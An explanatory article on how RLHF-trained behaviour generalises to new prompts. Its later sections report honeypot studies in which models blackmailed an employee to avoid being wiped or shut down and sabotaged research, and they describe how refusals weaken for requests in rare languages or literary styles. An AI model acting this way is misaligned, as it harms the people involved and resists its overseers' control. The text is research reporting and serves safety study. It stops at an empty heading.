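# Whether behaviour trained by human feedback generalises to new prompts, and why full coverage cannot be guaranteed

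## What does RLHF train, and what counts as a new prompt?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare the model's answers to a set of prompts, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the answers that the second model scores highly more likely. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had trained ChatGPT with this method, and other developers soon adopted it. The best-documented early version used tens of thousands of prompts. Users then send prompts that were not in the training data, and the model's behaviour on these is called generalisation in machine learning.

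### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a program that continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI had put through RLHF and other further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. A model's pretraining prior is how it would tend to behave after pretraining alone, and this prior remains wherever later training has no effect.

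The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the pretrained model GPT-3. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to predict those answers token by token, as it had learned to predict web pages.

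Next comes the reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and every ranking breaks up into pairs. If people preferred answer A to answer B on prompt x, training lowers this quantity:

−log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here r is the score and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The difference is the predicted log odds that a person prefers A, so a lead of 2 points means a predicted probability of about 88% that a person chooses A. These predictions are only moderately accurate. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on the preferences of some of their contractors matched the preferences of the others 69.6% of the time, while the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

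Only then does reinforcement learning begin. It used about 31,000 customer prompts, and no human labelled any of the answers, because the reward model did the scoring. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to raise this objective:

average over the training prompts x of [ expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) ]

The objective is the average score that the model's answers earn across the training prompts, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their probabilities for answers differ. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised. Without a penalty, the optimiser can find answers that score well but that people would dislike, because the reward model only approximates their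 judgement. For the final InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard language tasks.

Developers now also train models on feedback from other AI systems and on rewards that a program assigns, for example by checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. RLHF has become one part of what Lambert calls post-training, so "RLHF-trained" refers to a mixture of training methods.

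### What one correction does to other prompts

Suppose a user asks, "Why did Norway leave the European Union in 1994?" Norway never belonged to the Union; its voters rejected membership in a referendum that year. Suppose the model usually invents reasons for the departure, but one time in ten replies that Norway was never a member. People prefer the reply that corrects the premise, the reward model scores it higher, and the reinforcement learning step makes its tokens more likely.

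The model has no separate place in which to keep this lesson beside the Norway prompt. The step changes weights that take part in answering every prompt, so other answers move too, and this is why RLHF generalises at all. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study exactly this: how learning particular examples influences a model's predictions on others. The basic formula, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives for a single small training step, has three factors. When the model trains on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities of its answers to some other prompt x′ change by approximately

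−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

where η is the step size. G is the gap between what the model predicted for the training prompt and what the training called for; the further off the model was, the harder the push. K measures how similar the two prompts are to the model. More exactly, it compares how the outputs for each prompt respond to small changes in the weights, and if both depend on the same weights in the same way, K is large and the push carries over. A adjusts the result for what the model already predicted on x′.

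Ren illustrates this with a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One large training step on a picture of a "4" raised the probability of "4" for that picture. It also raised the probability of "4" for a 9, so the training generalised to the most similar digit, but wrongly. It hardly affected a 0. Such errors build up for a while and fade towards the end of training, presumably because the training set contains many correctly labelled 9s. A prompt that resembles the training prompts but has no counterpart among them gets no such correction.

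*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a similar formula for reinforcement learning. The change on any prompt is the sum of contributions from all the training prompts, each weighted by its reward and by its similarity to that prompt, as computed from the model. Part of that similarity is very coarse. In two models of about three billion parameters, the internal representations of unrelated texts pointed in much the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Under that condition, one component of the update favours the rewarded token in every context. Tomihari offers this as an explanation of why models give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. It also means that a correction on Norway has some effect on nearly all prompts, and much of this effect is unrelated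 to false premises. Finer distinctions between prompts have to come from the other component, which depends on how the representations respond to changes in the weights.

These formulas are approximations for one small training step and do not by themselves predict how a large model will behave after thousands of steps. They are still used in practice. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), applies the same decomposition to how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. To simplify the problem, it tracks only the first token of the answer, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses.

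The training objective does not determine whether the carry-over goes in the direction the developer wanted. The average and the drift penalty cover only the training prompts, so the objective does not penalise a change on another prompt as long as answers to the training prompts stay close to where they began. (InstructGPT's extra term for pretraining text does cover more than these prompts, but it rewards predicting the text and has no bearing on how to treat a user.) The Norway correction is equally compatible with the rules "check the premise of a question", "deny that countries have left the European Union" (a bad rule for a question about Britain), "contradict the user", and "say whatever the people comparing answers seem to like". More examples will rule out some of these, but not a false rule that agrees with the right one on every prompt in the set.

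This happens with real data. Ren gives the example of annotators who consistently rate longer or more polite answers higher. A model trained on their ratings may learn to treat length and hedging as marks of a correct answer. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural networks as models of the brain, makes the general point that generalisation is poor relative to our hopes, while the network always generalises correctly by its own internal standards.

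### Degrees and directions of novelty

A prompt distribution is the range of inputs a model receives in some setting, together with how often each kind occurs. For example, InstructGPT's training prompts were over 96% English. About 46% asked the model to generate text, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and 3.5% asked it to classify something. Prompts are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Strictly, the terms describe where prompts come from, so a very odd prompt can be in-distribution if the training source would occasionally produce it.

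*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 400 papers and distinguishes two kinds of change between training and use. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to any given input stays the same. Under label shift, the right response to the same input changes. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A chat assistant faces mostly covariate shift when new users bring new subjects, because the prompts change but what people want does not.

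Coverage is the share of the prompts a model will receive in use that are represented, at least in kind, in its training. The definition includes prompts represented only in kind because possible prompts vastly outnumber any training set, and nearly every long prompt is new word for word. A question about why Switzerland left the European Union is new only in its wording, since the Norway example covers it in kind.

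For decades, researchers tested models on data much like the training data. They split one collection of examples at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. Hupkes and colleagues describe how models reached human-level scores on many such tests by 2019 and then failed on data collected in a slightly different way. Ouyang and colleagues went further than a random split by taking their test prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training set, but those customers were using the same product for much the same purposes.

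How far a prompt lies from the training data, and in which direction, matters more than whether it counts as inside or outside that data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues this using a network that learns to recognise forks, with the training data as an island. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the shore, and the essay places most evaluations of language models about there. If training included forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, a gap with training data on nearly every side. A fork with two or six tines is in a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but its number of tines is outside the range in the data. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table against the light, is out at sea. The essay also places the step from training a model as a chatbot to trusting it with decisions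 about how to run the world out at sea.

A model trained to correct a false premise about Norway can meet several kinds of new prompt. Someone may word the question differently, ask why regulators withdrew a drug that they never withdrew, or write in Swahili. The false premise may appear in a report that the user wants summarised rather than in a question. It may also concern events after training, which the model cannot check from memory. In an agentic setting, where the model acts through tools over many steps, the premise may be part of an instruction to change a database, and acting on it can be harder to undo than giving a wrong answer.

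This distance is hard to measure, partly because a prompt can be new to RLHF but familiar from pretraining. Instructions about computer code were very rare in InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet GPT-3 could already handle such tasks when prompted carefully. Outsiders also often cannot see a large model's training data, and Hupkes and colleagues use the category "assumed shift" for studies that assume their test data is new. Even a developer with full access judges novelty in human terms such as topic and language, whereas carry-over depends on K, the model's own measure of similarity. Ren found that K usually matched human perception of similarity between digits, but this is weak evidence that it does so for requests.

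### Narrow fixes or careful reasoning

Two hypotheses about what RLHF teaches make different predictions about a model's behaviour on prompts far from the training set. The narrow-fix hypothesis is that each correction changes behaviour on prompts like the training examples and little else, so a well-behaved model is one that has received a great many narrow corrections. The careful-reasoning hypothesis is that a large and varied set of corrections teaches the model a general skill of working out what the user needs, checking the facts and likely consequences, and answering accordingly.

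A model with access to a company's payment system might be told, in Swahili, to refund every customer affected by a product recall that never happened, a prompt unlike any in its training. If training produced narrow fixes, the corrections about false premises have little influence, and the model relies on its pretraining prior and its practice with tools, so it probably starts issuing refunds. If training produced careful reasoning, the model looks for the recall, fails to find it and asks before paying anyone. The two hypotheses also predict different patterns of errors over many such prompts. A model with narrow fixes should fail more often as prompts resemble the training set less, even when the prompts are easy, whereas one that reasons carefully should fail on problems it finds hard, whether or not the prompt looks familiar.

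A single failure on a new prompt therefore does not prove that the model never learned the intended task. Hupkes and colleagues report that many studies treat such failures as proof that a model relied on superficial patterns instead, but the model in the refund case may have learned the task and just read Swahili badly. Success is not conclusive either, because the model may have learned a rule that is broad but wrong. For example, a model that had learned to contradict users in general would pass the recall test and fail on the next genuine recall.

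The careful-reasoning hypothesis also does not require RLHF to create the ability to reason. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert rejects this as a general account, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on a broad range of reasoning tests. He accepts a related view for lighter training, that it draws out abilities already present in the base model. On that view, a model may well be able to check a premise before RLHF begins, and the corrections determine how far from the training prompts it will do so without being told.

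## How well does RLHF-trained behaviour carry over to new prompts?

RLHF-trained behaviour carries over well to new users and topics, but less reliably to new languages and formats. In controlled comparisons, a model trained with RLHF usually answers unfamiliar prompts better than the same model with supervised fine-tuning alone. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest much of this advantage comes from the variety of the training data rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

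### InstructGPT on new users and rare kinds of prompt

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts for InstructGPT from a web page where customers tried out earlier versions of the model. They removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. On test prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training set, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a prefix designed to make it follow instructions.

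The contractors who judged these answers had also supplied the training data, so the model might just have learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups came from the same hiring firms, so the result is only weak evidence of what people with very different expectations would prefer.

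Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of the fine-tuning data. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, whereas GPT-3 produced more story prompts. InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3. This evidence is anecdotal, because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and kept no statistics. They also noticed that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already write French and answer questions about code, so it was presumably the tendency to do what the prompt asks that carried over.

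In a test of toxic language, InstructGPT followed bad instructions as well as good ones. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The contractors who labelled the training data had put helpfulness to the user first.

Correcting false premises carried over poorly to new prompts. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises.

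Ouyang and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from either of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, did not help much. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively, although it had learned from only tens of thousands of prompts. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted the model to write things.

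### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of the training process produces this generalisation in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-N sampling, all based on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised model generates N answers (16 in this case) and the reward model selects one, without any reinforcement learning.

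Researchers trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on summarising news articles. They trained another set to follow instructions, then tested them on two new test sets: AlpacaEval, which draws on a variety of other instruction collections, and Sequential Instructions, whose prompts each contain several steps that often build on each other. GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer.

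RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, familiar or new. A model can score higher everywhere and still lose just as much when the prompts change, so this alone does not show that RLHF generalises better. The drop was similar for all three methods on the news articles and on AlpacaEval. RLHF's drop was much smaller than supervised fine-tuning's only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with distance from the training data, which is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one test set.

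RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect. Raising the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, the obvious remedy, lowered both quality and diversity.

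### Errors in the reward model

RLHF relies on generalisation twice. First, the reward model has to score answers that no person has compared. Then the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains, has to behave well on prompts for which the reward model never scored an answer. The policy learns the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives high scores to made-up medical claims that are stated confidently, reinforcement learning makes such claims more likely, and a policy that generalises well will produce them on new prompts too.

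In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the drop in performance from Reddit posts to news articles came mostly from generating summaries rather than scoring them. Their reward model picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. People also agree with each other less about the news summaries, so the reward model's real loss of accuracy may be close to zero. Yet best-of-16, which uses the reward model to choose among 16 candidate summaries, declined as much as the supervised model that wrote the candidates.

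LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) studied the first stage in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small reward model that had learned to judge English summaries and translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. They then measured the model's accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

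| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

New prompts reduced the reward model's accuracy only slightly, while new kinds of answer reduced it by more than six points. Machine translation may account for some of this, since it can blur the difference between two summaries. LeVine and colleagues then replaced, inserted or deleted words at random to control the size of the shift. When the answers changed slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. With larger changes, confidence fell as well and calibration became excellent.

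The small effect of new prompts is only limited reassurance, because the reward model seems to have judged answers partly without regard to the prompt. Its accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected even when the prompts consisted of random words. Such a model would struggle with questions that contain false premises. For example, "It never joined the European Union" is a good reply to someone who asks when Norway joined but a bad one if they ask about Britain, and the model needs the prompt to tell the difference.

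Overconfidence on slightly unfamiliar answers matters because reinforcement learning produces such answers. The reward model learns from comparisons of earlier models' answers, and the policy's answers then become less like these as training continues, although the drift penalty limits how far they move.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained model's probabilities then imply a score for any answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that these implicit scores generalise worse than those of ordinary reward models, losing up to 7% accuracy on answers that a different model wrote. But it also cites a finding that reward models trained on easy tasks can still help a policy improve on harder ones.

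### Does reinforcement learning itself generalise better?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) state the stronger claim in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which jack, queen and king all counted as 10, then tested it with prompts that changed the values to 11, 12 and 13 and stated the new rule. Reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised training lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that switched from compass directions to "left" and "right", accuracy per step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with supervised training.

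This experiment used a program to check outcomes and assign rewards, so it leaves out the reward model and its errors. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) also used this kind of reward in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, where they trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model on mathematics alone. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions, the model's average score was 45.7 before training. It rose to 53.2 with reinforcement learning, but fell to 21.1 with one version of supervised training and 29.0 with another. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's output probabilities much less than supervised training did.

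Later work has found problems with the supervised side of these comparisons. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and then checked what the failing models were doing. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they told the model to use numbers for its moves but accepted only the old words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model did almost as well as in training, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction, presumably because the instructions had never varied in training.

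Lin and colleagues sharply raised success on unseen commands by using four random words for the moves in each training example and stating their meanings in the prompt. When the training answers also included worked reasoning, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on harder puzzles as well.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. After one pass through about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions, Qwen3-14B improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Weaker models gained little or nothing from the same data, and the training made the models more willing to comply with harmful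 requests.

The most direct comparison of reinforcement learning and supervised training so far is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. With the same number, about 138,000 in all, supervised training generalised as well as reinforcement learning did, even though some 98,000 of the answers were wrong. Supervised training on a mixture of answers from two models did better still. The larger datasets contained more of the rare methods for solving a problem, and the models trained on them used these methods more often on the general tests.

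These results weaken the slogan considerably. Reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training when both start from the same prompts and supervised training sees only one answer to each, but the advantage can disappear when the data are equally rich. The results don't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, because Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model that had already been through it, and such a model also wrote 90% of the answers in Hou and colleagues' best mixture. Reinforcement learning is at least a convenient way to produce varied data suited to the model.

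There is also some confusion about what "generalise" means. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), for example, uses "out-of-distribution" for general abilities from pretraining that the supervised training did not target. A test of those abilities mainly measures whether the model has forgotten anything. A model can keep all its old abilities and still fail to apply newly trained behaviour to a new prompt.

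### Following instructions of a new kind

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly how well models follow new types of constraint. Developers often use a test called IFEval to measure how well a model obeys constraints such as a limit on the number of sentences. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, and Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval and 20.7 on IFBench. After its full original training, which added DPO and reinforcement learning, it scored 82.4 and 28.9.

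The new constraints are harder by design (one requires a response to contain two statements for every question), so poor generalisation does not explain the whole gap. Still, further training on a wider range of constraints helped. Pyatkin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the DPO version of the model, using the 25 familiar types and 29 others, none of them in IFBench. Its score on the new types rose from 25.5 to 44.6.

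The range of examples within each type also mattered. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included that range. Training on a wider range than the test used worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better. After this training, however, the model tended to prioritise the constraint over the task, and its score on a general test of answer quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

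### Human preferences in new domains

The closest recent follow-up to Kirk and colleagues' work is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which again trained models on human judgements of Reddit summaries and tested them on news articles. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which an AI judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's summary to the reference. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, and GRPO is a newer one that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

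| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap between Reddit and news scores, which is 31.8 points for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO, and conclude that DPO specialises too much. But the three methods did about equally well on news, and DPO's gap is large because it did much better on Reddit. The pattern did not recur in a second model, OLMo-3-7B, where DPO's gap was within a point of zero and GRPO's was 8.3. On news, GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by about 4 points with OLMo, compared with 23 with Llama.

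Another experiment trained the models on judgements about cybercrime requests and tested them on requests about violence. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that refusals did not transfer. But Llama had probably not learned to refuse even on cybercrime, where GRPO raised its share of safe answers only from 38% to 44%. On violence, the share rose from 33% to 40%. KTO, which learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, raised OLMo's share of safe answers much more, from 36% to 75% on cybercrime and from 48% to 76% on violence.

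Behaviour can also carry over where it does not belong. Models trained on an engineering forum did no worse on cooking questions, according to the AI judge. But one of them, asked about the vegetables under a roast turkey, wrote at length about smoke and oven fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooks, these models' scores fell by three to four points.

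Kirk and colleagues' main findings therefore mostly hold for these newer models. Preference training still tends to beat supervised fine-tuning on new prompts, though the margin differs greatly between models, and it still makes answers less varied. In Karouzos and colleagues' summarisation test, a measure of how much answers varied in meaning fell from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.24 after DPO. The models trained in the controlled experiments were all open and had at most 27 billion parameters, so applying the results to the leading commercial models takes some extrapolation.

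### Mild shifts and average scores

The new prompts in these studies were fairly similar to the training prompts. Summarising a news article is much the same task as summarising a Reddit post, and a cooking question is a lot like an engineering question. None of the preference experiments tested a chat-trained model on using tools over many steps, which differs much more from its training.

Average scores also obscure rare failures. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a failure that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in it. If it did appear, it would lower the score by a third of a percentage point. In win rates, a clumsy answer and a dangerous one also each count as one loss.

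## In which new situations has it failed to carry over?

The best-documented failures occur when models move from chat to agentic settings, a bigger shift than any in the experiments on summaries and forum answers. Models that decline harmful requests in conversation have taken similarly harmful actions when they had tools and a long task to finish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced one such failure mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. Even in chat, models can refuse less reliably when a request is in an unfamiliar language or style.

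### Claude 4's blackmail

In a honeypot evaluation, researchers stage a scenario that gives a model a chance to misbehave and record whether it does. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email, with instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that senior management has approved wiping it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes threatened to expose Kyle unless he called off the wipe. They often wrote in their reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail" and then put the assigned goal first.

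Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless unintentionally rewarded such behaviour.
2. Other parts of the training, such as the training for capabilities, generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, so Claude had not learned how to behave in such scenarios and fell back on its pretraining prior.

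They concluded that gaps in the training data were largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was ordinary chat without tools. This had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting. The reward model seems to have had the same gap. When Kutasov and colleagues used it to select training examples from scenarios like the honeypots, this worked even less well than just removing the examples in which the model misbehaved. They suspect that the reward model did not score good behaviour reliably in that setting.

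Some of the evidence comes from changing the training data. Claude behaved better in the honeypots after training on better examples of good conduct, and also after training on documents that changed its expectations of AI systems. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) to chat-based training tasks. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, yet the model improved faster on the honeypots. The effect was small but significant. Because the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

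Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model. If this training had been causing the misbehaviour, more of it should have made the model behave worse, but its behaviour improved even in the version without any special preparation. They used only tasks that target harmlessness, which they expected to be the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The result is therefore decent evidence that the safety training was not rewarding blackmail, but weak evidence about capabilities training, which the experiment left out.

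Training in agentic skills has weakened safety in some models. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models, including some closed commercial ones, became more willing to carry out harmful tasks after training on harmless examples of web navigation and code writing. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), chat models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool ran whole series of harmful searches when nudged slightly towards searching. A penalty on internal activity associated with harmful searches restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without making the models worse at answering ordinary questions.

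Gaps in training coverage are still the best explanation for Claude 4's blackmail, because they fit both what the training data contained and the improvement after Anthropic changed that data. Training for capabilities may also have contributed.

### Falling back on the pretraining prior

A model with no safety training relevant to a prompt still has to produce a response. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the honeypot prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. It had probably learned from science fiction how an AI behaves when someone threatens to shut it down.

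In a honeypot that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that the model had learned some of its safe behaviour as specific to a character called Claude. If the assistant in the training data is nearly always Claude, "Claude behaves well" and "an AI assistant should behave well" fit the data equally well, but only the second carries over to an AI with another name. The name explains only part of the misbehaviour, which was still quite common when the AI was called Claude.

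Later experimental models trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave, answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5, which never resorted to blackmail in their tests.

In a more direct test, Kutasov and colleagues changed the prior itself by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of the stories was written with blackmail or the other honeypots in mind. They then gave the model the same general chat training as a comparison model that was not trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots. A prior learned from text can therefore affect what a model does with tools. The experiment does not show that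 science fiction caused the original blackmail, because good examples could reduce misbehaviour whatever its cause.

### Chat training and agentic behaviour in other models

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the problem is general. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and often gives it a memory. The agent therefore differs from a chatbot in the inputs it receives, the actions it can take, the feedback it gets over many steps and the way it works through problems. Good behaviour has to carry over across all of these differences at once.

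An AI that is about to be replaced would see very different inputs in a safety questionnaire than in its work as an agent. In a typical questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update to a new model. Nothing identifies this as a moral decision, and the agent has to work out for itself that the email is about its own replacement. RLHF usually compares two answers to one short prompt, so its training data look much more like the questionnaire.

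Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several experiments suggesting that trained behaviour can fail to carry over when language models act as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even without any special effort to get around their training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same with agents that control a web browser. Lynch and colleagues tested agents based on models from all the leading developers and found that they blackmailed employees to avoid a shutdown, with the highest rate at 96% of cases.

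In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard RLHF to a model that was already misaligned, meaning that it tended to act against its developers' intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the model then behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have thought the problem solved. The experiment does not show how often ordinary models behave this way, since this one was misaligned before the RLHF began.

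There is also evidence that safety training can last in agents. *ClawSafety* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, cites Plaut's finding that the effects of safety training survived later training for helpfulness. *ClawSafety* treats this as support for its hypothesis that safety in chat does not fully transfer to agents, because the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed between the two settings. The support is indirect, since surviving later training differs from carrying over to a new setting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves call the evidence preliminary and say it is unclear how large the difference between chat and agents generally is.

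Training models as agents should help, but it may not be enough. Other companies can put the same model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and good behaviour in one scaffold may not carry over to another.

### Mismatched generalisation

In 2023 Wei and colleagues introduced the term "mismatched generalisation" for a more general version of this problem. A model learns its capabilities from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of requests. As a result, it can understand and fulfil some requests that it has not learned to refuse. For example, a model may have learned Swahili from the web while nearly all its examples of refusing are in English. It may then answer a dangerous question in Swahili that it would refuse in English. A model that knew no Swahili would not have this problem, so new capabilities can create new safety failures unless the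 safety training is extended to cover them.

Refusals have been less reliable in languages that are rare in the training data, and changing only the grammatical form of a request can also weaken them. Current models refuse nearly all harmful requests in the familiar, plainly worded forms that safety tests use, but they comply much more often when the same requests are written in an unfamiliar literary style.

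*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that such failures occur because reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behaviour more or less likely and adds no new abilities. After safety training, a model refuses more often but still has the knowledge to produce harmful answers. The paper concludes that refusals are unlikely to carry over to kinds of attack absent from the training data.

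The first part is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. InstructGPT's training also drew mostly on abilities GPT-3 already had, yet the habit of following instructions carried over to French and to computer code. Whether a refusal carries over depends on which features of a request the model has learned to respond to. The refusal should survive a change of style if the model responds to the harm itself, but it will not if the model responds partly to typical wording.

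The same mismatch occurs on a large scale in agentic settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that training in tool use and multi-step tasks usually aims to improve capabilities rather than alignment. A model can therefore become very good at long tasks while its training in what not to do still comes mostly from short conversations.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

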